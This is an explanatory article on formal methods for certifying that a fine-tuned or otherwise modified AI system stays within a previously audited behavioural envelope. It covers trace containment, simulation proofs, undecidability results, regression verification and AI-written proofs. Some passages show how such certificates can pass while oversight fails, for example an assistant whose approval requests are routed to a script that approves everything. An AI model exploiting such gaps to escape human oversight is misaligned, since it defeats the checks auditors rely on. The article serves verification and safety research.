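# Certifying that a modified AI system's behaviour stays within a previously audited envelope

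## What it means for a modified system to stay inside an audited envelope

Before an AI system is deployed, its developer or an outside auditor may examine its behaviour and accept it. Engineers then usually change the system. They fine-tune it (train it further on new data), compress it to run on cheaper hardware, rewrite the code around it, or replace the controller that turns its outputs into actions. Each change produces a system that nobody has audited, and auditing again each time is slow and expensive. Researchers in program verification, control engineering and machine learning have therefore looked for ways to show, without repeating the audit, that the changed system does nothing outside what the audit covered.

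The audited system, or old version, is the system that the auditors examined and accepted. The modified system, or new version, is that system after a change. A trace is the record of one run. The envelope is the set of traces, or the limits on their probabilities, that the audit accepted. Containment means that every trace the modified system can produce lies in the envelope. A containment certificate is a checkable object, such as a proof, a relation or a numerical bound, that implies containment under stated assumptions.

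### Traces, and a small example

A trace lists, in order, the inputs a system received and the actions or outputs it produced, but not what happened inside it. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) makes the same distinction between externally visible behaviour and internal states. This is convenient for neural networks, since two networks with very different weights can have the same traces.

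A deterministic system has only one possible trace for given inputs. A nondeterministic system has several, with no probabilities assigned to them. The variation may come from the timing of parallel processes or from a detail the modeller left unspecified. A random system gives each trace a probability. *The Big-O Problem* (Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) models random systems as labelled Markov chains, which have finitely many states. At each step, the chain emits a symbol and moves to a next state with a fixed probability, so every finite sequence of symbols has a probability. A language model is a random system when it samples its words and, hardware effects aside, a deterministic one when it always picks the top-ranked word.

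An example is an office assistant that can read a request, ask a person for approval, draft a text, and publish. The audit's rule is that every publish in a trace must have an ask somewhere before it. When version A, the audited system, reads a request, it commits either to asking and then publishing, or to drafting and then stopping. B, C and D are modified versions of A.

| Version | Behaviour | Longest traces | Contained? |
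|---|---|---|---|
| A (audited) | reads, then either asks and publishes, or drafts | ⟨read, ask, publish⟩ and ⟨read, draft⟩ | (the reference) |
| B | reads, always asks, then publishes | ⟨read, ask, publish⟩ | yes |
| C | reads, then publishes at once | ⟨read, publish⟩ | no |
| D | does nothing | the empty trace | yes |

Unfinished runs count as traces here, so A has five: the two in the table, plus ⟨read, ask⟩, ⟨read⟩ and the empty trace. D's only trace is the empty one. D passes because A also has that trace, and containment limits what a system may do without requiring it to do anything.

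### What can serve as the envelope

The most literal envelope is the old system's set of traces. It requires no written specification, and *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) presents this as the attraction of regression verification, the practice of checking a program against its earlier version. But the envelope is narrow. A version of the assistant that reads, asks, drafts and then publishes falls outside it, even though that version fully obeys the audit's rule.

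A looser envelope is a set of permitted traces that the audit established. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) gives the standard form, in which a trace property P is a set of traces and a system with trace set T satisfies P when T ⊆ P. If the audit showed that A's traces lie in P, a new version's traces must be shown to lie in P too, but the new version need not resemble A in any other way. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, use such envelopes for C functions. In one example, a function should trim a box by a fixed margin, but the old version trims only the width. Their contract requires the width after trimming to equal the width before minus two and does not constrain the height. A language model proposes such contracts, and a verifier discards any that the old version does not meet.

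How much such an envelope protects depends on what the traces record. Under the rule "publish only after ask", an assistant that asks, is refused and publishes anyway still produces the permitted trace ⟨read, ask, publish⟩, because the trace doesn't include the person's answer. To rule this out, an auditor has to record the answer in the trace as an input and allow publishing only after a yes.

For random systems, sets of traces are often too permissive. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every word in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Unless the sampling procedure cuts off improbable words, the model's traces include every possible text, so they contain the traces of any modified version. The envelope has to limit probabilities instead. Suppose A asks in 90% of its runs and drafts in 10%. A new version that drafts in 90% of runs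 adds no trace, but it makes drafting nine times as probable. An envelope that lets no trace become more than twice as probable excludes that version and admits B, which raises the probability of asking only from 0.9 to 1.

Chistikov and colleagues show that a factor that holds for every single trace also holds for every set of traces. This is because (a+c)/(b+d) is never larger than the larger of a/b and c/d, so pooling traces cannot raise the ratio above the largest single-trace ratio. A limit on single traces therefore also limits the total probability of all traces with an unapproved publish, for example. D does worse under this envelope than under the others because, if stopping counts as an outcome, D stops before reading with probability 1 and A never does, and no finite factor covers that difference.

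### Containment, equivalence and single properties

Two systems are equivalent if each is contained in the other. B is contained in A but not equivalent to it, because B never drafts. Many deliberate changes break equivalence because they alter the behaviour the engineer wanted to alter. The repaired box function, for example, returns a different height. Charalambous and colleagues order the kinds of equivalence by strictness. Full equivalence requires both versions to terminate on the same inputs and return the same outputs, old bugs included. Partial equivalence requires agreement only on inputs where the old version terminates. Conditional equivalence requires agreement only on inputs where the old version already satisfied a chosen property, so the engineer is free to repair its behaviour on the others.

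Containment can also be too strict for ordinary edits. *Specification and Inference of Trace Refinement Relations* (Antonopoulos, Koskinen and Le, 2019) compares two versions of a loop modelled on a web server. The old loop receives a message and sends a reply. The new one checks authorisation in between. It also logs on different occasions, so neither version's set of traces contains the other's. The comparison works again if the engineer looks only at runs with valid messages, successful authorisation and no logging, and ignores the authorisation check, which somebody has to judge harmless. Antonopoulos, Koskinen and Le tested their tool on 37 pairs of programs, and almost all of them needed adjustments of this sort. They wrote the pairs themselves, partly to exercise the tool, so the proportion among everyday edits could be quite different.

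It takes less work to pick one property and prove it again for the new version. *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) does this by reusing the old proof's summaries of procedures that have not changed. The result covers only the chosen assertion. Version C, for example, passes a check that the assistant never publishes twice. If all of a new version's traces are also traces of A, the new version keeps every safety property of A (every requirement that something bad never happens), including those nobody wrote down, but it may not meet other kinds of requirement that A met.

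### Sound checks and complete checks

A containment check either certifies a modified system or refuses it, and the system either is contained or is not, so there are four possible outcomes. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering researcher, names them in Communications of the ACM with terms that avoid the usual confusion over "false positives". Certifying a contained system is an accepted desirable, and refusing one is a false alarm. Refusing a system that is not contained is a caught violation, and certifying one is a missed violation. A check is sound if it has no missed violations and complete if it has no false alarms.

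A check that refuses every system is trivially sound, and one that certifies every system is trivially complete. Meyer argues for sacrificing completeness before soundness, because a false alarm wastes effort while a missed violation lets the error through. But Meyer also warns that in practice false alarms make an analysis tool useless, because people stop reading its reports, and so proposes measuring precision, the share of refusals that are real violations. Suppose a sound check examines 100 modified versions, of which 90 are contained, and certifies 60. All 60 certificates are correct, but 30 of the 40 refusals are false alarms, so the check's precision is 25%.

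### Why no check is perfect for all programs

For programs in general, a check without errors of either kind cannot exist. The proof rests on the halting problem: given any program P and input I, decide whether P ever stops when it runs on I. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such pair. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, where "contained" has the different sense of confining an AI, used this to prove that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will harm people. Their construction needs little change to apply to envelopes:

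1. Take any P and I, and write a modified assistant M that reads, then runs P on I internally with no visible action, then publishes.
2. If P never stops on I, M never gets as far as publishing. Its only traces are the empty one and ⟨read⟩, so M is contained.
3. If P does stop, M produces ⟨read, publish⟩, so M is not contained.
4. A check that is sound, complete and always finishes would therefore reveal, for every P and I, whether P stops. Turing's theorem excludes that.

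The audited system in this argument is the toy assistant A, whose behaviour anyone can list in full, so all the difficulty comes from the modification.

No sound check can eventually certify every contained system, even if it is allowed to run forever on systems that are not contained. If such a check existed, we could run it on M while running P on I. Either P would halt or the check would certify M, and either result would tell us whether P halts on I. The check would therefore let us solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

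Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves, showing that no algorithm can determine, from the certified safety of the present version, whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. This theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right verdict on every modification, but it allows a sound check that certifies some modifications and refuses the rest. It therefore doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have their safety certified to persist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, stress that the limit concerns arbitrary systems. Combining components that are proved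 to have a property, using only operations that preserve it, produces an infinite family of systems that provably have it too. Meyer makes the same point about halting, for which existing analysers give sound answers on very large classes of programs.

### What containment costs for finite systems

The halting argument does not apply to a system with finitely many states, but such a system may still be far too large to check. Melo and colleagues note that a network with a fixed input of L bits always finishes, so trying all 2^L inputs would settle any question about its outputs. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels at 8 bits each, that means 2^6272 inputs. The halting problem returns if the network runs in a loop, as when an agent calls a language model until it emits a stop marker, unless there is a hard cap on the number of steps.

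The standard model of a finite system is the finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an action. The automaton is nondeterministic if two arrows with the same label can leave the same state. A is nondeterministic, since reading can lead either to a state from which it will ask or to one from which it will draft. Containment between finite automata is decidable. *An Efficient Finite Tree Automata Library* (2012) describes the usual method for automata that read trees, which include sequences as the simplest case. The method makes the larger automaton deterministic, takes its complement (everything that automaton rejects), and looks for a trace that the complement shares with the new system.

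In effect, the method follows the new system step by step and keeps a list of every state the old system might be in. When C is the new system, the list after *read* holds two states, "will ask" and "will draft". Neither allows publishing, so the list is empty after *publish*, and C has a trace that A lacks. When B is the new system, the list never becomes empty.

Those lists can make the check slow, because an automaton with n states has 2^n possible lists, or about a million for 20 states and 10^30 for 100. The problem is PSPACE-complete: an algorithm can solve it in memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the automata, and every other problem solvable in such memory can be translated into it. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all instances. *Efficient reduction of nondeterministic automata with application to language inclusion testing* (Clemente and Mayr, 2017) reports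 that people typically run the exact methods on automata with 15 to 100 states, and that Clemente and Mayr could handle 1,000 states and more by shrinking the automata first. The antichain algorithm of De Wulf and colleagues, as *On the Use of Quasiorders in Formal Language Theory* (2020) explains, never builds the deterministic automaton explicitly and discards redundant lists as it goes. Simulation relations, which pair new states with old ones, give a faster check that is sound but incomplete.

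The exponential growth in computation comes from nondeterminism in the envelope, which an auditor can partly control. The rule "publish only after ask" needs only a deterministic automaton with two states, "no ask yet" and "asked". Checking a new version with m states against it requires examining at most 2m pairs of states. If an audit ends in a rule of this form, every later check takes little computation. That may not be true if the audit leaves only the old system's own traces as its reference.

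Chistikov and colleagues report that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two finite probabilistic systems give every trace the same probability. But they prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether one system's probabilities are bounded by some finite multiple of the other's, even for labelled Markov chains. This second problem becomes tractable if each trace can arise along only one path through the states.

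Networks are compact descriptions of very large automata, so comparing them can take much more computation. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer (the architecture behind most language models) in which each position attends to exactly one other. They prove that deciding whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it can require memory exponential in the size of the transformers. For deterministic automata, the same question takes polynomial time. Deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all is just as hard, and this is equivalent to checking whether its behaviour stays within an empty envelope. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a related result by Agarwal (2026), that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard even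 for plain feed-forward networks. These results describe worst cases, and the transformers in the EXPSPACE proof encode enormous counters. A trained network and a lightly fine-tuned copy may be much easier to compare.

### What every certificate takes for granted

Under any method, a certificate's value depends on how accurately the audit describes the envelope. Suppose A has a rare trace in which it publishes without asking, and the auditors missed it. Because that trace is one of A's own, a modified version that publishes without asking every time is still contained. Accepted reference material does contain errors. When Charalambous and colleagues ran their checker on EqBench-C, a public collection of labelled program pairs, they found nine pairs wrongly labelled as equivalent. An envelope can also fail to restrict anything. If a contract's precondition can never hold, any function passes,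 and their checker reports such a pass as inconclusive.

The proof also has to describe the system in use. Proofs about networks often treat the arithmetic as exact, but computers round, and in floating-point arithmetic the order of the additions can change the sum. Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore limit their claim about fixed-precision arithmetic to a fixed order of evaluation. The same weights running on another chip, or with a new system prompt, may be a different system from the one certified.

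Finally, the environment has to fit the model. The assistant's certificate treats *ask* as a question that reaches a person. If the company later routes these questions to a script that approves everything, every trace stays inside the envelope even though no person is approving anything. Inputs can also break a certificate's premises. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate about how far edits to a text can shift its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside a model. The theorem behind the certificate is sound, but it applies only when an inequality holds, which it did for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. The certificate is therefore useful to a service that handles long documents, but mostly does not cover short hostile queries.

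## Proving that one program's behaviours are contained in another's

A realistic program has too many traces to compare one by one, and some of them never end. The standard solution is to compare states instead. If every state that the new version can reach has a partner in the old version that can match its next step, the old version can match whole traces as well. Hesselink (2018), in *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications*, attributes the word "simulation" for such a pairing to the computer scientist Robin Milner, who introduced it in 1971.

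### Forward simulation

Call the new version N and the old version O. Each has a set of states, one or more start states, and steps. The notation s –a→ t means that action a can take a system from state s to state t. A forward simulation from N to O is a set R of pairs (s, u), where s is a state of N and u is a state of O, that meets two conditions:

1. For every start state s of N, R contains a pair (s, u) in which u is a start state of O.
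2. If R contains (s, u) and N has a step s –a→ t, then O has a step u –a→ v with the same action, and R contains (t, v).

Trace containment follows by induction on the length of a run. The claim is that for every run of N with n steps, O has a run with the same n actions, and R relates the two final states. For n = 0 this is condition 1. If the claim holds for n, then for any run of N with n + 1 steps, O can match the first n steps and reach a state that R relates to N's state at that point. By condition 2, O can then take a step with the same action as N's last step, and R relates the resulting states. Every finite trace of N is therefore a trace of O. The argument also covers infinite runs, because each round only adds to the end of O's run.

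*A Theory of Normed Simulations* (Griffioen and Vaandrager) describes the benefit of simulation proofs as replacing global reasoning about runs with local reasoning about steps. The local check can be small, as with versions A and B of the office assistant. The audited version A has six states: start, will-ask, asked, published, will-draft and drafted. Version B, which always asks, has four.

| State of B | Partner in A | What B can do next | A's matching step |
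|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | read, to has-read | read, to will-ask |
| has-read | will-ask | ask, to asked | ask, to asked |
| asked | asked | publish, to published | publish, to published |
| published | published | nothing | none needed |

These four pairs are a containment certificate. Anyone can verify that B is contained in A by checking three steps and one start state, without knowing how the engineer found the pairs. For version C, which publishes right after reading, the attempt fails at the second row. C's state after reading must be paired with will-ask or will-draft, and A cannot publish from either.

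Real programs also take internal steps, which don't appear in the trace. The usual definition lets O match an internal step of N by doing nothing, and lets O take internal steps of its own before or after a matching action. This makes checking harder, since matching one step of N may now take a sequence of steps of O. Griffioen and Vaandrager note that it is then undecidable whether a given relation is a simulation, even if the underlying logic is decidable. Their remedy is a norm, a value that has to fall each time O takes an internal step while catching up. Since the norm cannot fall for ever, O must eventually catch up, and the checker only has to consider one step of O at a time. They came up with the idea while writing a computer-checked proof of how devices on a FireWire connection elect a leader.

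### When the new version chooses later

A chooses between asking and drafting while it reads, so afterwards it is in either will-ask or will-draft. Version E postpones the choice. After reading, it is in a single state, has-read, from which it can either ask and then publish, or draft. E has the same five traces as A, so E is contained in A and the two are equivalent.

Yet no forward simulation from E to A exists. The start states must be partners. When E reads, A must read too, so the partner of has-read is either will-ask or will-draft. If the partner is will-ask, A cannot match E's step to drafting, and if it is will-draft, A cannot match E's step to asking. Adding both pairs to R doesn't help, because condition 2 applies to each pair separately.

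A forward simulation does exist in the other direction, from A to E. It pairs both will-ask and will-draft with has-read, and E can match every step A takes. This proves that every trace of A is a trace of E, but certifying E requires the converse.

This kind of false alarm can easily arise in practice. A planner that used to fix its whole plan at the start and now decides as it goes has changed in the same way as E.

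The repair is to give each new state a set of old states as its partner. These sets are the lists of possible old states that the exact method for finite automata keeps, and the check again fails only if one of them becomes empty. For E the pairs are:

- start with {start}
- has-read with {will-ask, will-draft}
- asked with {asked}
- published with {published}
- drafted with {drafted}

From has-read, E can ask or draft, and in each case one member of the set can do the same. The check is complete because, if N is contained in O, O can produce every trace that N produces, so no set ever becomes empty. The drawback is that the number of possible sets grows exponentially.

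Ordinary forward simulation has no such gap if O is deterministic. Each trace then leads to only one state of O, so each set has one member, and a forward simulation exists whenever N is contained in O. An auditor can therefore avoid the false alarm that E causes by writing the envelope as a deterministic rule, such as "publish only after ask".

### Working backwards and guessing ahead

Sets are not the only repair. A backward simulation keeps single old states as partners but matches a run from its end. It has three conditions:

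1. Every state of N has at least one partner in O.
2. If N has a step s –a→ t and v is a partner of t, then O has a step u –a→ v from some partner u of s.
3. Every partner of a start state of N is a start state of O.

The partners of E's state has-read are A's states will-ask and will-draft, and every other state of E has the state of the same name in A as its partner. Suppose E reads and then drafts, so the run ends in drafted. A's only step into drafted comes from will-draft, which is a partner of has-read, and the step into will-draft comes from start. Matching from the end works because E has already chosen between asking and drafting by then.

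A backward simulation matches runs starting from the last state, which an endless run doesn't have, so it can lead to a wrong certificate. Suppose the old version picks a number at the start, with no upper limit, retries a failed request that many times and then stops. The new version retries forever. Pairing the new version's only state with every state of the old one gives a backward simulation. Every finite trace of the new version is also a trace of the old one, but the endless run is not. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* therefore allows backward simulations only if each new state is paired with finitely many old ones. An auditor who cares only about safety properties can drop this restriction, since any violation shows in a finite part of a trace.

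Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport achieved the same effect by adding variables to the new version, an idea they proposed in 1988 and published in full in 1991, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*. A refinement mapping is a forward simulation in which each state of the new version has exactly one partner, so it is a function. E has none, because has-read would need two partners. A prophecy variable solves this by holding a guess about what the program will do later. When E reads, the variable takes the value "ask" or "draft", and from then on E may only do what the variable holds. This splits has-read into two states, each with one partner in A. For every run of the original E, one of the guesses is correct, so adding the variable leaves E's traces unchanged and is therefore legitimate. *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (2026) explains that such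 variables are used when the specification makes a choice before the implementation does.

A history variable records a program's past. Suppose E enters the same state, *finished*, after either publishing or drafting. A function on E's states cannot map *finished* to both *published* and *drafted*. Adding a variable that records E's last action separates the two cases.

Abadi and Lamport proved that these additions are enough under certain assumptions. If N is contained in O, there is an extension of N with history and prophecy variables that has a refinement mapping to O. The assumptions concern systems that have, besides their steps, a supplementary requirement on infinite runs, such as that every request eventually gets a reply. Hesselink lists three:

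- N is machine closed: every finite run that N's steps allow can continue into an infinite run that meets N's supplementary requirement.
- O has finite invisible nondeterminism: after any finite trace, O can be in only finitely many states.
- O is internally continuous: if an infinite run follows O's steps and looks from outside like a run that O allows, then the run itself meets O's supplementary requirement.

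The toy assistant A, with six states and no supplementary requirement, satisfies both conditions on the old version, but larger systems may not. Hesselink gives the example of a database whose prophecy variable would have to guess a transaction number that has no natural upper limit. Hesselink instead uses eternity variables, whose value is fixed before the run begins and never changes. This replaces all three assumptions with a single weaker one: whenever the new version may stay in its present state for ever, the old version may also stay in its own. Proofs on paper can contain unnoticed errors. Hesselink presented an earlier version of the theory in 2002 without this condition, which made its completeness theorem incorrect, and noticed only when the proceedings were already in print.

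By these theorems, a suitable relation exists if N is contained, but someone still has to find it. No tool can always do so, because containment is undecidable for programs in general. The methods that follow all find the relation with little effort by using the similarity between the two programs.

### Checking what a compiler did

A compiler takes one program and produces another that should behave the same way, so its output is a modified version of its input. Proving a whole compiler correct is laborious. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed in *Translation Validation* (1998) to leave the compiler unverified and check each of its outputs. Their compiler translated Signal, a language for control systems, into C. The procedure has four steps:

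1. Describe the source program and the compiled program in one notation, as systems of states and steps.
2. Build a mapping from compiled states to source states, mostly by working out which C variable holds which source variable.
3. Write the two conditions of a simulation as logical formulas about this mapping.
4. Pass the formulas to an automatic prover. If it proves them all, this compiled program is contained in this source program.

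A proof may fail because of the compiler, the mapping or the prover, so a person has to investigate each failure. A successful proof covers only one compilation, so each new one needs its own check.

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to LLVM, the framework behind widely used compilers for C, C++ and Rust. The tool compares a piece of code before and after optimisation. Lopes, Lee and colleagues ran it on LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs. But Alive2 unrolls each loop only a limited number of times, so it can miss a violation that needs more repetitions. Its developers chose to risk missing violations in order to avoid false alarms, which is the opposite of what Meyer recommends. That choice makes sense for finding bugs, but a pass from such a tool certifies containment only for runs within the loop limit.

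Loops cause trouble for sound validators too. Suppose the source program fills a table row by row, and the compiler rearranges the loops so that the compiled program fills it column by column. The finished tables are identical, but halfway through, the compiled program holds a half-filled table that the source program never holds, so the mapping can't match it to any source state. Pnueli and colleagues later added a separate rule for such cases, which checks that the rearranged repetitions don't depend on one another.

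The alternative is to prove a transformation correct once, for every program it will process. Allain, Bour and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tail Modulo Cons, OCaml, and Relational Separation Logic* for an optimisation in the compiler for the OCaml programming language. A function that builds a list by calling itself normally keeps every unfinished call in memory, and runs out of room on a long list. The optimised function first creates a list cell with a hole in it, which the next call fills with its result, so no call has to wait for another. Allain and colleagues used a simulation argument to prove that any behaviour of the transformed program is a behaviour of the source, including running forever and getting stuck.

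The theorem states that the optimised program's behaviours are contained in those of the source program. Requiring equivalence would have been too strict, because OCaml does not specify the order in which a program computes the parts of a new list cell. The source program therefore has several possible behaviours, and the optimised program may have only some of them. The proof holds for a small model language that leaves out many features of OCaml, so it does not cover the compiler's own code.

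Proofs about complete compilers have taken far more work. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

### Comparing successive versions

Compilers apply a known list of transformations, whereas a programmer may change anything. What helps is that most edits are small. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman built regression verification around this in *Regression Verification* (2009). Their method compares two versions function by function:

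1. Match the functions of the two versions, and begin with those that call no others.
2. Rewrite every loop as a function that calls itself.
3. Replace these self-calls, in both versions, with one placeholder U. The prover knows nothing about U except that equal inputs give equal outputs. Functions that have already passed the comparison also become placeholders.
4. The remaining code has no loops, so an automatic checker can decide whether both versions return the same output for every input.

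Suppose a function sum(n) adds the numbers from 1 to n. The old version returns 0 if n is 0 or less, and otherwise n + sum(n−1). The new version computes sum(n−1) first and then adds n. With the placeholder U replacing the recursive call in each version, the checker compares n + U(n−1) with U(n−1) + n and finds them equal.

A proof that the outer calls agree can assume that the inner ones do without being circular, because it is again an induction, this time on how deeply the calls nest. The innermost call makes no further calls, so its result agrees without any assumption, and agreement at each level then implies agreement at the level above. The induction needs the nesting to end somewhere, so the result covers only inputs on which both versions terminate, and a new version that hangs can still pass.

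Now suppose the new version adds two numbers per call, returning 0 if n is 0 or less, 1 if n is 1, and n + (n−1) + sum(n−2) otherwise. This is correct, but the checker has to compare n + U(n−1) with n + (n−1) + U(n−2), and it has no information relating U(n−1) to U(n−2), so the check fails. Unrolling the old version once, by replacing its inner call with its own definition, fixes this because both sides become n + (n−1) + U(n−2). *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* describes a way to find the necessary unrolling automatically when one exists.

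Placeholders can also hide too much. Deleting a test for whether an absolute value is negative doesn't change a program's behaviour, because the test could never succeed. But once U stands in for the absolute-value function, the checker can no longer establish that. *ARDiff* (Badihi, Akinotcho and colleagues, 2020) uses heuristics to choose which shared code to hide and which to leave visible. On a benchmark of small methods, many with loops and complicated arithmetic, it settled 86% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 47% to 69% for earlier tools, and 55% of the non-equivalent pairs. It reached no verdict on the remaining 14% of equivalent pairs, even though these were single methods, far smaller than a whole application.

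### Looking only for new failures

Many edits are meant to change the output, and then a proof of equivalence is the wrong goal. Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Assertion Checking*, ask for less. An assertion is a condition that must hold when a program reaches a certain line, for instance that an index lies within an array. Their method looks for inputs on which the old version satisfies all its assertions and the new version violates one. It works like this:

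1. Combine both versions in one program that runs them on the same input.
2. Let each version record a violated assertion in a flag instead of stopping.
3. Search for facts that link the variables of the two versions inside matching loops and functions.
4. Use these facts to prove that whenever the old version ends without a violation, the new one does too.

A function that adds up the first n entries of an array with m entries can read outside the array, because nothing in the function guarantees that n is at most m. An ordinary verifier therefore warns about a possible out-of-bounds access in the old version and in every later one. If an engineer changes the function to skip negative entries, the sum changes, but the old and new loops visit the same positions in the same order. Using that fact, the tool proves that the new version stays within the array whenever the old one did, so it gives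 no warning. If the engineer had instead made the loop run one entry too far, the new version would fail on an input with n = m = 10 where the old one did not, because the positions run from 0 to 9 and the new version would read position 10.

Here the old version stands in for the missing assumption that callers never pass too large an n. If a caller does pass one, both versions fail, and the change still passes the check. Such a certificate is weaker than trace containment because it covers only the assertions. It also allows edits that every equivalence-based method would reject.

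This method also fails when the two versions' loops no longer line up. If the new version reads the same n entries from last to first, it is exactly as safe as the old one. But when the new loop has checked only position 9, the old loop has checked only position 0, and no simple fact links the two. The tool would need a statement of what the old loop will have checked by the time it finishes, which is much harder to find automatically. Lahiri and colleagues called their evaluation preliminary. A related technique in *Verification Modulo Versions* (2014), by Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, substantially reduced the number of warnings on two large code bases.

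### What machine-written proofs have changed

Where automatic tools fail, people can still write the proof by hand, but few have, mainly because it takes so much work. The usual point of comparison is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers, Trustworthy Systems, wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand about 7,500 lines of C. They put the whole project, including design and implementation, at about 25 person-years. *Case Studies*, a catalogue of verified software in use, gives about 20 person-years for the original verification.

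Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a program vast numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. It turned the tests into statements about all inputs and wrote proofs, which the proof checker Rocq verified. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 entry points and show that no input under 64 MB causes a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux.

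The gap between a few weeks and 20 person-years is partly a difference between tasks. The seL4 proof establishes, by forward simulation, that the C code follows an abstract specification of everything the kernel should do, which is a much stronger requirement than the absence of crashes. Comparing line counts doesn't help, because machine-written proofs are long-winded. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title, and RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines, three times the whole of seL4's, but nobody has to read these proofs as long as the checker accepts them. Even so, a few weeks of work can now cover 123 libraries that nobody would have paid experts to verify. The guarantee also covers cases that testing rarely reaches. One of the bugs that Claude found, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input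 of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

All 239 results are proofs of a property, and none compares two versions. This matters most where Claude repaired a bug and then proved the repaired library free of crashes, as RBC-Ukraine reports. Such a proof does not show whether the library otherwise does what it did before. A repaired image decoder that returned a blank picture for every input could still be proved free of crashes. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, wrote a proof with Claude about the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to memory. This proof also does not show whether the checker behaves as an earlier version did. Lean (2026) reports that the work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and that Sergey still had to supply the new proof ideas.

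Some machine-written proofs do compare two programs:

- Paraskevopoulou, in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude prove that one stage of CertiRocq, a compiler for Rocq programs, preserves the meaning of every program it transforms. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related stage. Claude adapted their proof, and Paraskevopoulou guided it without writing any proof code.
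- Theorem's *lf-lean* covers the translation of 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq into Lean, another proof language, with a proof for each that the translation matches the original. AI models managed 97% on their own. People solved six very hard statements in about two person-days, after which the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people alone would have needed 2.5 person-years for the proofs, plus three months for the translation.
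- Google DeepMind proved that the compiled encryption library of the messaging application Signal matches a specification, as Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports. This took 5.3 million lines of Lean. Like the seL4 proof, it compares a program with a description of what it should do.

None of these projects compared two successive releases of the same program. The closest is Theorem's *lf-lean*. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is stating the right property about the right model. *lf-lean* removed this difficulty because software generated the definition of a correct translation for all 1,276 statements, so no person had to judge what "correct" meant in each case. The software could do this because it had the original to compare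 with. A modified system also has an original, the audited version.

The formal model of a program remains a weak point. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions of the standard Python interpreter into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. A second agent has accepted 4,071 functions so far, and the work has produced 418 bug reports. But the link between each copy and the original C code rests on tests with tens of thousands of inputs, so if the tests missed a difference, theorems proved about the copy could be false of Python. The code that a verified program depends on can also contain errors. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.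 The proof about zlib did not cover the runtime.

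## Which audited properties carry over to the modified system

A containment certificate is useful because it allows the auditors' conclusions about the old version to carry over to the new one, though only some kinds of conclusion do so automatically.

### Requirements judged one trace at a time

Let T(O) and T(N) be the sets of traces of the old and new versions. A requirement that can be judged on a single trace defines a set P of traces that meet it. The audit established T(O) ⊆ P and the certificate establishes T(N) ⊆ T(O), so T(N) ⊆ P. Because this holds for any P, the new version meets every requirement of this form that the old version met, whether or not an auditor thought of it.

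*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives examples of safety and liveness properties. Two safety properties are that a program never writes to the network after reading a file and that each operation stays within the rights of the user who requested it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting a response. No finite record can refute this property, because the response may still come. For liveness properties, the comparison therefore has to include infinite runs, such as the run of the version that retries a failed request forever.

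Computer scientists usually call containment "refinement". Mantel (2001) reports that most standard forms of refinement preserve safety and liveness properties, so developers need not recheck them at each stage.

### The assistant that does nothing

Version D of the office assistant, which never acts, is contained in A and so keeps every safety property of A. For example, it never publishes without asking, because it never publishes at all.

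D passes because unfinished runs count as traces. Lamport and Schneider (2021) explain in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* that this follows from the usual way of describing a program, which lists the steps the program may take but does not require it to take any, so a run may stop anywhere. An engineer who wants progress has to add a requirement, for example that a run may not end while a further step is possible.

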